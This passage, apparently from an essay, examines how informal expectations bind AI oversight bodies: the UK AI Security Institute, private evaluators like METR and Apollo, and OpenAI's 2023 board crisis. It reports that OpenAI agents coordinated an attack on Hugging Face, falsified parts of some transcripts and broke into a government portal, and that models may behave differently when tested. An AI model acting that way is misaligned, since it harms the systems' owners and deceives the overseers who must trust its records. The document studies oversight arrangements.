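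By then, ministers had begun to act publicly on the institute's findings. In April 2026, the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders* told companies that the institute had found Anthropic's Mythos model substantially better at cyber offence than any model it had previously assessed. The letter also said the institute estimated that frontier models' capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. The warning came from ministers, who could have left the institute's measurements alone without anyone accusing them of ignoring advice.

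The institute published two letters that autumn. In September, Henry de Zoete wrote to a parliamentary committee about access to models. The second letter, in late November, was a briefing on AI risks that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had asked the institute to publish. *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times, quotes the main passages. The institute wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", and it thought that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months". On 30 November, Burnham read its conclusion to the Liaison Committee, a panel of select committee chairs that questions the Prime Minister. The institute was "highly uncertain" but believed that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's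 ability to oversee and control them.

Less than a year after the government stressed that the Trends Report was not a prediction, the institute gave the head of the government a prediction. The institute had evidence for it. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own had been doubling every eight months, that by February the doubling time was under five months, and that the strongest models since then were improving even faster. But drawing a conclusion about human control from these measurements also requires judging how fast safety techniques will improve, which no test of an existing model can settle.

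The institute's evidence most clearly became advice in the November letter. The letter gave the decision-maker an assessment of where the present course was leading, though the passages the press quoted do not recommend a particular policy. It is less clear that ministers are now expected to answer such letters. Burnham did answer this one, announcing a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and calling for international agreement on four "guardrails": human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and AI that serves the public good.

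However, Burnham chose to make the letter public, and it supported a programme he already wanted to promote. He had told the United Nations in September that Britain should help draw up global standards. A letter that embarrassed him would be a much better test. For example, the institute might write that his proposed agreement was too weak to work, and he might neither publish the letter nor reply. If MPs then complained that the public was entitled to the institute's warnings, that would be good evidence of an informal mandate to warn in public, and of a matching expectation that ministers respond. For now there is one precedent, and there is a respectable reason for it, since the institute sees models that the public cannot examine.

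### What Parliament expects of the institute

One MP has already rebuked the institute for not working with Parliament as expected. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Liam Byrne (2026), the Labour MP who chairs that Commons committee, complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to a request for a meeting and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away for the party conferences. "This is not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament," he wrote on 7 September.

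The departure drew criticism, so by Hart's test there is a rule here. The episode is weak evidence about AI, though, because Commons committees have formal powers to call witnesses and expect cooperation from every public body. More unusually, Byrne wrote to the director and only copied in the minister, although civil servants normally answer to Parliament through their ministers. He was treating the institute as an institution in its own right, a status it does not have in law.

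The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee kept closer to the usual route by putting a policy question to the minister who could change the policy, rather than asking the institute whether its own arrangements were good enough. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter of 4 September, the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, whether voluntary commitments from developers were still sufficient. The letter followed the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

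### The standards task

*We need to draw a line in the sand*, the release in which Downing Street offered companies independent evaluation, also sets out the institute's newest task. The institute "will publish details on new international standards for discussion" before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Britain takes over the presidency of the G20, a group of leading economies, in 2027, and Burnham wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI.

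Writing a standard differs from measuring what a model can do, because a standard sets out what developers ought to do. The 2023 paper anticipated something like this work, since it expected the institute to lay the foundations for "technically grounded international governance". The words "for discussion" also keep the task clear of the paper's exclusions, because governments would still decide whether to adopt the standards. Some governments may not want to. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, a Bloomberg report, says that Trump dismissed worldwide regulation of AI as a "globalist scheme".

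The prime minister gave the institute this task openly, whereas American officials reportedly answer to the White House under an undisclosed arrangement. That open instruction is enough to explain why the institute would carry out the task, but an informal mandate could develop afterwards. If governments endorsed the standards but created no body to enforce them, developers would probably ask the institute whether they complied, and customers would want to know its answers. Its opinions would then work much like a regulator's rulings, even though its founding paper says it is not a regulator.

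Some in the governing party would prefer to change the institute's written mandate. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) pointed out that Labour's manifesto had promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies" that build the most powerful models, and that more than a year later the government had introduced no bill. The article proposed the institute as "the regulator of choice". That would settle how much authority the institute's opinions carry. But it would also change its relations with the companies, which supply the models it tests and which Downing Street has asked to work with it on the new standards.

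### The access dispute of 2026

Until the late summer of 2026, the institute's access to unreleased American models looked secure. Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a minister telling the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was "one of only a handful of organisations" to have had access to both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before their release. The minister presented this as proof that Britain was "not a bystander" in AI security. The access then became uncertain within a few weeks.

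| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that Anthropic has withheld its latest model, Mythos 5.1, from the institute, and an opposition leader raises the report in Parliament |
| September | De Zoete's letter confirms that the institute lacks the model |
| 24 September | Politico reports that the White House has asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until US officials have reviewed them |
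| 25 September | Bloomberg reports that a British official has confirmed the request |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports that the White House has reversed its position |
| 12 October | Narayan announces that the institute is testing the latest generation of models |

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that access "was restored" after 17 days. That is the interval between the Politico and Telegraph reports, so it measures how long the American policy was publicly known, but the institute had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 9 September. It is also unclear whether the institute ever received that model. The only model Narayan named on 12 October was Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but the reported request had gone to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian Express adds that ministers never confirmed that the institute had lost access more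 widely.

The reports also disagree about why Anthropic held the model back. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* says that the company did so because of the American request. Business Standard says that Anthropic gave the institute no explanation. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute's September letter, which says that Anthropic "made clear" at the model's release that no organisation outside the United States had access. The quoted wording does not identify who made that decision.

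According to Mint, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a senior American official told Politico that it had been "our policy with every new frontier model". This claim is difficult to check. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release at the start of September, which would be consistent with such a policy only if American agencies had finished with Astra first. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* reports that the stated purpose was to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models. The report appeared the day after Australian officials disclosed that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health data portal.

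Anthropic may have been under more pressure than the word "request" suggests. After the export control earlier in the year, the company had good reason to do as the White House asked, whatever it had promised the British. If Anthropic instead acted on its own initiative, it chose to suspend a voluntary practice. The available reports fit either explanation, although the timing makes White House pressure more plausible.

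### Whom the practice of access had bound

The dispute is a fair test of whether voluntary access had become a duty. There were precedents for access, and Kelly, in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, notes that Anthropic had given the institute an earlier Mythos model when it launched in April. There was also a reason to grant access, since outside testers can find faults before criminals do. But neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is on record as saying that it owed the institute its models. Anthropic described the limits on Mythos 5.1 as a matter of availability, and OpenAI declined to comment on the White House request.

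The reaction to Anthropic's departure was mild. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* reports that Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked about it at Prime Minister's Questions on 9 September. Burnham replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep people safe. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said that the institute continued to work closely with industry, "including Anthropic", and pointed to its test of GPT-6 Astra the week before. Neither Burnham nor the spokesperson accused Anthropic of breaking a commitment, and the company is not known to have lost any British business. A government that depends on a company's goodwill has a motive to keep its complaints private, so the mild language is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be. Still, the episode gives little reason to think that developers feel obliged to give Britain access.

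The expectation was much stronger on the British side. The founding paper required the government only to seek access. But when the institute did not have access to one model, its director had to explain why to MPs. He listed what else the institute could test and cited its "trusted relationships" with developers. The Cabinet Office gave journalists a similar answer. Bloomberg's reporters wrote that the American request put the institute's future impact in doubt. Nobody involved seemed to think it was enough to say that the arrangements were voluntary and a company had declined.

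Ministers then worked to get the access back. In the speech reported by The Tribune, Narayan described several weeks of effort with the American government and the developers, from a gathering that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland to talks at the UN General Assembly in New York. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, another Bloomberg report, says that he credited the King's event with the breakthrough. No text requires this access, but ministers put considerable diplomatic effort into restoring it, evidently because they believed that they had to keep the institute supplied with the latest models and that failing to do so would damage them.

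This was an informal mandate, but it was awkward because it bound people who could not fulfil it on their own. The British government was blamed when the models did not arrive, although developers and the White House controlled them. The White House had no comparable obligation. It changed its position after lobbying, and Narayan avoided promising that the new arrangement would last.

### The data ethics board

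An earlier British body shows that an expectation can give little protection when nobody powerful has a stake in it. The government created the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation in June 2018 to advise on the use of data and AI. Computer Weekly's *UK government quietly disbands data ethics advisory board* (2023) quotes the original remit of the centre's advisory board, which included advising government "on the need for specific policy or regulatory action". This written remit was a clearer duty to advise than the AI Security Institute has ever had.

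The government closed the eight-member board on 9 September 2023 without announcing it. The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers*, which first reported the closure, found that officials had changed the board's web page without sending subscribers an alert. One member said they had learned of the decision in August, at short notice. The interim chair, the Cambridge professor Neil Lawrence, said he had "strong suspicions" beforehand but that nobody had discussed the closure with him.

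The members had come through the standard public appointments process and kept minutes of their meetings. According to the member who spoke to The Record, their varied backgrounds helped to give the centre its independence. But the appointments process does not stop a minister from closing the board once the members' terms end. The department replied that it had appointed the members for a fixed term and now preferred to consult a broader group of experts. It broke no rule by closing the board, though the member told Computer Weekly that there had "certainly" been an option for it to continue.

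Accounts of what the government had promised about a statutory basis are vague. The Record says the centre was "initially touted" as a possible independent body with a statutory ability to scrutinise how the public sector used algorithms. A former senior official recalled that when the centre began, there was a question of whether it would move out of government onto a statutory footing or become an arm's-length body, and said "the assumption was that was where we were headed". Neither outlet quotes a minister committing to a bill or a date. English courts sometimes hold a public body to a clear promise, but an assumption among officials is a much weaker basis for a claim. In 2023 the department instead brought the centre entirely under its own control.

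Few people outside the field seem to have objected. The closure drew some critical press coverage, and on 26 September several former members published a blog post about their time at the centre, in which one of them looked forward to supporting its work. Ministers faced almost no consequences for departing from what the officials had assumed. The former official thought ministers had lost interest long before the closure, as the centre operated under four prime ministers and seven secretaries of state.

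The AI Security Institute has no firmer legal footing than the data ethics centre had. Its founding paper calls it "established for the long-term" but makes its funding for the rest of the decade conditional on a continuing need. However, influential people would notice if it disappeared. It has survived a change of governing party, Burnham has built his G20 plans around it, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up similar organisations. Closing it quietly would be almost impossible in 2026. That protection depends on ministers staying interested, as it did for the centre, whose staff had also once believed they were ahead of almost everyone else in the world.

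### The case for leaving the institute informal

One advantage of the present arrangement is speed. The government built the Taskforce's research team in four months and turned it into the institute without waiting for legislation. Kyle could add a team on criminal misuse on the day he announced it, and Burnham could assign work on international standards in a press release. AI developers release new models every few months, so an institute that needed an amended statute for each new task would often be late. But a minister could end a line of research just as fast, as the treatment of bias showed.

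The second claimed advantage is recruitment. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with bringing excellent technical staff into government even though it pays less than private companies. Informality may not explain much of this success. Researchers may join to examine unreleased models alongside capable colleagues, and a statutory body could offer them the same, though it would probably have to spend more of its budget on lawyers and formal procedure.

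More evidence supports the argument from developers' trust, which is that a company may be more willing to show its weaknesses to testers who cannot fine it or block a launch. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute has identified dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. According to the Trends Report release, the time its testers needed to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules, rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models. The institute's cooperation with developers may have contributed to that improvement, but it cannot explain all of it, because the institute also found that the strength of safeguards varied widely with each company's effort.

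Trust did not get the institute access to Mythos 5.1, though, and critics of voluntary access take this as proof that Britain needs a legal right to examine models. Stuart Harvey, the head of a data company, told ITPro that the country "shouldn't need their permission" and should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. Such a condition would give developers a commercial reason to cooperate. It might still not have secured access in September, because a model that a company offers only to American organisations is not operating in Britain, and a British statute could not have released Anthropic from an American order.

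Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who admire the institute, recommend that it depend less on early access. They want it to help British testing firms become trusted providers and to do more research on verifying what AI systems and their developers are doing. They acknowledge that the work with testing firms would go beyond the institute's present remit, and that widening the remit would need "a conscious political decision".

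## Private evaluators and their terms of access

Private evaluators depend on developers even more than the British institute does, because no government lobbies for them when a company withholds a model. Two of the best known are METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do on their own, and Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme, or covertly work against their developers. No statute assigns either organization the work described here. Each wrote its own mission and negotiates a separate agreement with the developer for each job.

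An evaluator's access agreement typically settles which models it can examine, for how long, whom it may talk to, what it may publish and who pays. The agreement lapses when the job ends, but the public's idea of what METR or Apollo is for carries over to the next job, even if its terms are much narrower.

### Tests before release and reviews of risk reports

Until recently, evaluators usually tested a model shortly before its release. OpenAI said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had given outside testers, including METR and Apollo, early versions of its o3 model and the final candidates for launch. It reported their findings "where possible and relevant" in its system cards, the documents that a developer publishes alongside its models. OpenAI therefore decided how much of the results would appear in the document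 that most people read. It has also described such results as a supplement to the tests under its Preparedness Framework, its own policy on dangerous capabilities, so the company still decides whether to release a model.

Apollo Research still does this kind of work. Its *Scheming research* lists a July 2026 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in which Apollo looked for deception, scheming and sabotage and compared the model with earlier versions.

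METR's reviews of Anthropic start from a written report rather than a model. Anthropic writes the report about a risk, such as sabotage by its own models, and METR publishes a separate review of the argument. For the first review, in October 2025, METR (2025) received drafts with and without redactions and asked for more evidence, which Anthropic gave in writing and in conversation. Both organisations then revised their texts several times. METR concluded that Anthropic's redactions were justified on balance. It also described the process in an appendix, because readers could not otherwise have known how much the two organisations had influenced each other.

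In its March 2026 review of Anthropic's report on the Opus 4.6 model, METR (2026) judged the company's redactions against four criteria and tried to mark each conclusion that relied on non-public evidence. For its work on Anthropic's account of automated research, METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers several developers. Each gave METR its most capable internal model, including the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out as it works). Each also shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI internally. METR sent every developer a private report, and the developers approved which non-public facts could appear in the public one.

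METR designed this exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone is releasing a model. With repetition, participation that began as a favour could come to be expected. A developer that took part twice and then dropped out would probably have to explain why, although it had never promised to continue.

### Six days at OpenAI

The most detailed published account of an evaluator's terms comes from the investigation of July's Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated the attack. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, from the nonprofit Redwood Research, joined them under contract.

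OpenAI originally planned for the team to spend two days on its premises, from the evening of 29 July. It then invited them back twice, for two days each time, in response to concerns they had raised privately. The second visit followed a report that raised questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and the third followed another report that pointed out gaps.

Six days is still short by METR's own standard. METR had published a proposal on 28 July for how outsiders should investigate such incidents, according to its blog. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports METR's estimate that a full investigation could take weeks or months, while a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner; OpenAI allowed the narrower kind.

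OpenAI also limited the investigation's scope to events between 26 June and 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of the company's own infrastructure. The researchers did not examine how OpenAI had conducted its own inquiry or what it planned to fix. OpenAI's separate report drew partly on the researchers' work, but they did not see it before publication or check its claims.

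OpenAI and the researchers agreed at the outset that the researchers could describe the general scope and terms of their engagement, but that OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the researchers paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the researchers revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. They state on the title page that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

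METR accepted no payment, as is its standard policy, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. It needed the models because nobody could have read some 1,300 very long transcripts in the time available, so the team gave much of the reading to AI agents that it called "often-unreliable". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Greenblatt's later description of the agents' analyses as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand".

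### The role evaluators disclaim and the role others give them

METR has said for years that it is not an overseer. It described its early work with OpenAI and Anthropic as informal pilots, and it tried to dispel the idea that it had official oversight relationships with all the leading developers and would warn the public if it found something alarming. Transluce, a newer nonprofit that studies how models behave, takes a similar position. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that embedded assessments "cannot supplant other forms of public transparency, accountability, and oversight".

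Others describe the same work in grander terms. When OpenAI let four outside organisations into its offices in November, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* said they would have access "to ensure its AI models are doing as they should", though none of the four had undertaken to ensure that. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* collected reactions to a similar announcement by Anthropic. John Strand, who owns a security company, called it "exactly the type of oversight and transparency people have been asking for".

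Developers contribute to the confusion, though usually with more careful wording. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI called its outside testers "an additional layer of validation for key risks". That is accurate if it means that outsiders also ran some tests, but a customer could easily think they had approved the model. Anthropic has compared its arrangement with METR to placing permanent inspectors in large banks, but bank inspectors work for a regulator that can punish the bank, and METR has no such power. Jacob Krell, of the security company Suzu Labs, objected to the comparison on staffing grounds. He told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab" and that large banks get whole teams of resident examiners.

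The role others attribute to evaluators is not yet an informal mandate, because no known evaluator has acted on it against its own terms or suffered consequences for failing to. A clear test would arise if an evaluator noticed something dangerous outside its agreed scope. If it kept quiet and the danger later became public, its disclaimers would probably not protect its reputation.

### The pledges of September 2026

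The Hugging Face attack weakened the case for testing only finished models. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the incident, which arose much earlier in development. It wrote that some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that others depend on the company's procedures, which nobody can test by querying a model. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. Apollo therefore asked for evaluators to work inside the companies with access equivalent to an employee's.

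Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed this in an essay earlier that month and committed his company to it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made the same commitment for his company on 12 September. Altman promised "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR story. Neither promise came with an agreed definition. Employees have different levels of access, so the phrase could mean anything from a researcher's full access to the training code to just a desk and a laptop.

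A second commitment followed on 29 September, when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Descriptions of what they promised vary. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says they committed to "independent external auditors". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says "auditors or evaluators", and OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by ITPro, refers to "independent assessments of our safety controls".

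These differences matter because an auditor usually checks a company against a fixed standard and gives an opinion on whether it complies, while an evaluator may only report what it found. A short pilot on a narrow question could count as an assessment but hardly as an audit. Because the accord is voluntary, a court is unlikely to settle which reading is right.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI presented its November pilots as fulfilling the accord, the looser commitment, and did not mention Altman's pledge. He thinks the pilots plausibly satisfy the accord but clearly fall short of the pledge.

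### What the companies then agreed to

Anthropic chose Accenture, a consulting company, as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developers they assess. Under Anthropic's own criteria, an evaluator should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. A firm as large as Accenture might meet Anthropic's condition on dependence but still fail the open letter's condition on other business.

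In October Anthropic gave a METR team much broader access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, describes three tiers of evaluator, with METR alone at the top. Groups in the bottom tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Those in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

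OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) appeared the same day. The published terms show that these agreements can differ considerably.

| Agreement | People and time | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
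| Anthropic and METR | Six researchers | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have | Anthropic cannot block a report but can ask METR to remove narrow categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Six researchers for four months | Agreed claims, models and periods, and employees whom OpenAI selects | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |
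| OpenAI and Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models, and OpenAI may request redactions |

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. It can set its own priorities, but only within "agreed access, resources, and safety arrangements". According to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that the scope of a second METR assessment, on whether OpenAI's monitoring systems can recognise such behaviour, was still under discussion.

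Goodfire's arrangement is harder to call oversight. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some of them, and Mowshowitz says the arrangement looks "a lot like Goodfire doing contract work". He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

The conditions on talking to staff drew the most criticism. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* says that Apollo can suggest employees to speak to, but OpenAI chooses them. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can report what an employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain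 how it limits the conclusions.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Tomek Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for outside evaluators of the Hugging Face attack before the company fired him and two other safety staff. He called Altman's phrase "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Korbak may well bear a grudge, but his reading fits the terms of access, and Transluce itself writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

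OpenAI's departure from the pledge drew objections, which Hart would count as a sign that people thought a rule applied. So far, the objections have brought the company little beyond bad publicity. Its critics are also holding it to a public promise by its chief executive, and they need no unwritten duty to argue that he should keep it.

The published terms contain little about removing an evaluator. OpenAI must approve each Transluce researcher in advance and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce's summary of the terms gives no procedure for ending the pilot early, but a developer has little need for one in a six-week pilot. Transluce hopes to begin a broader assessment in early 2027, though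 the details are not final. Infobae reports that Transluce also plans to study how OpenAI uses test results to decide whether a model is ready for release. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement to the broader assessment.

Evaluators seem to be taking on a duty that began without any legal basis: telling readers about the conditions they worked under. The Hugging Face report sets out its terms at length. Apollo calls its right to explain its limits an essential part of the pilot, and Transluce will list what access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Readers cannot judge a clean result without knowing what the evaluator was allowed to examine. Goodfire came closest to departing from this practice, and Mother Jones criticised its description of "deep access" as the vaguest of the four. The AI Evaluator Forum has begun to codify the practice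 in a standard, AEF-1, under which Transluce will document its conditions.

### Whether dependence on access softens findings

METR's own investigators provided the best evidence that dependence on company access influences evaluators. In a footnote to the Hugging Face report, Wijk and colleagues write that METR relies on strong working relationships with companies. They knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and they say this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They add that they stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

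The authors admit that OpenAI's comments led them to change the report's emphasis and tone. The admission is credible because it reflects poorly on them, and it suggests that emphasis and tone are where to look for softening. Readers can at least partly check a number against the evidence in the report, but they cannot check whether an earlier draft put an embarrassing fact in the first paragraph or described it more bluntly. Emphasis and tone are also what a press summary is most likely to pick up. Some of the changes may have made the report fairer, but outsiders cannot tell without the drafts.

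Restrictions on what evaluators can write about probably do more damage than gentle wording, and they limit even a fully candid evaluator. The experiments behind the July attack used an unreleased internal model alongside GPT-5.6 Sol. Under its November terms, Transluce could not publish results about such a model while it remained internal.

The same report is the first piece of evidence that reputation keeps evaluators candid. It stated that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts examined, both unflattering to OpenAI. The company had invited its authors back twice after critical drafts, and it engaged METR again in November. No developer is known to have cut off METR or Apollo over a harsh finding. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny that autumn, and dropping METR would have looked like retaliation. A developer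 under less scrutiny might be less tolerant of criticism.

METR reported in August that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months. This gives it some protection, since it can refuse payment from the companies it examines and survive losing any one of them. But it cannot buy access to unreleased models, and without access it would have much less to report. METR also disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026, one of which involved the theft of a key to public models. The disclosure suggests candour, but the incidents also give developers a defensible reason to limit what evaluators can see. That makes it harder to tell whether a developer that limits access is being cautious or hiding something.

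A good reputation seems to protect an evaluator's freedom to describe the limits on its access more than it helps the evaluator avoid them. In late September, Apollo argued publicly that meaningful testing required access equivalent to an employee's. Seven weeks later it accepted considerably less from OpenAI, said so openly, and called the pilot a first step. If Apollo had refused, OpenAI could have turned to another evaluator, and it was already offering a different deal to each of the four evaluators.

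Comparing what evaluators find with what they publish would give a much better answer than any of the evidence above. The Transluce agreement will let one small group make that comparison, because the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted findings.

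## OpenAI's board and its duty to humanity

Unlike most oversight bodies, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal power over the company it oversaw, but its purpose was vague. In November 2023 the directors used that power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. They broke no written rule, yet within five days they agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted against him left the board. OpenAI later gave much of the oversight to a board committee on safety and security. In 2025 two state attorneys general obtained written commitments about that committee's powers.

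### The board's position on paper

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and in 2019 set up a company to raise money from investors. OpenAI said at the time that the nonprofit's board controlled the company. All investors and employees signed agreements that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter came first, even at the expense of their own financial stakes. In the Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, OpenAI declares, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." It also promises to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does, and to start assisting that project.

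The company's operating agreement set the same priorities. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by AI policy groups that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, quotes a clause giving the duty to the mission and the Charter's principles "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". OpenAI advised investors to view their investments "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft had invested more than $13 billion by 2024, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University, but had no seat on the nonprofit's board.

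A majority of the six directors could add or remove members, and *Non-profit motives*, a November 2023 article, describes the board as "answerable only to itself". The board was therefore almost completely independent on paper. Altman seemed to accept this, since he told an interviewer in June 2023 that the board could fire him and that this was important.

None of these texts specified when dismissing a chief executive would serve humanity. One director might reasonably think humanity needed OpenAI to stay ahead of less careful rivals, while another might think humanity would be better off without a company whose board could not trust its chief executive. Humanity could not correct either of them. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries under state law,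 in this case "all of humanity". But her office did not open its review of OpenAI until October 2024.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday 17 November 2023, four directors dismissed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and the three independent members, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. They also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chair of the board. The only public reason they gave was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications" with them (quoted in O'Brien, 2023). OpenAI named its chief technology officer, Mira Murati, interim chief executive (OpenAI, 2023). The directors had told Microsoft only shortly before the announcement. Brockman resigned that day, and three more people reportedly left, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki (SiliconANGLE, *AI coup*, 2023).

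On Saturday, investors and executives pressed the board to bring Altman back. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, told staff that the dismissal was not a response to malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. He meant to reassure them, but he also ruled out most of the reasons that might have persuaded them the board was right.

Talks at OpenAI's office failed on Sunday. The directors replaced Murati, who by then was campaigning for Altman's return, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Another candidate had reportedly turned the job down, according to Search Engine Journal's running account.

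By Monday morning Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft. OpenAI's employees then published a letter threatening to follow them unless the whole board resigned and reinstated both men. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees signed at first, and the number soon passed 700. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said publicly that he regretted his part in the board's actions.

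The new chief executive, Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of Altman's wrongdoing, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Late on Tuesday 21 November, the two sides agreed that Altman would return as chief executive under a new board made up of former Salesforce co-chief executive Bret Taylor, economist Larry Summers and D'Angelo. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

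### What gave the staff their power

Mass resignation is usually an empty threat, because most people cannot afford to leave without another job. But according to the letter, Microsoft had assured the signatories that there were positions for all of them. Microsoft also supplied OpenAI's computing power and held a licence to much of its technology, so a group that moved there could have continued much the same work. Microsoft could therefore leave the board's decision with almost no effect, even though it had no vote on the board.

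The employees also had money at stake. OpenAI was arranging for staff to sell shares to investors led by Thrive Capital at a valuation of about $86 billion, roughly three times the figure from earlier that year. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, and it went ahead only in early 2024, after his return. Nobody can say how many people signed for the money, out of loyalty, or because their colleagues were signing. The employees had agreed in writing that the mission came before their stakes, but the board could not use that agreement to stop anyone from leaving.

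### The expectations that the directors broke

In the staff letter, the signatories made two complaints that show what they thought the board owed them. They wrote that the directors had never provided written evidence for their allegations, despite many requests, and that the directors had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

OpenAI's governing documents did not require the directors to explain a dismissal to employees. A duty to humanity that comes before profit must also allow, at least in principle, for a case in which the company should close. But the employees evidently thought that the board had to pursue the mission through OpenAI and give reasons for anything that put the company at risk.

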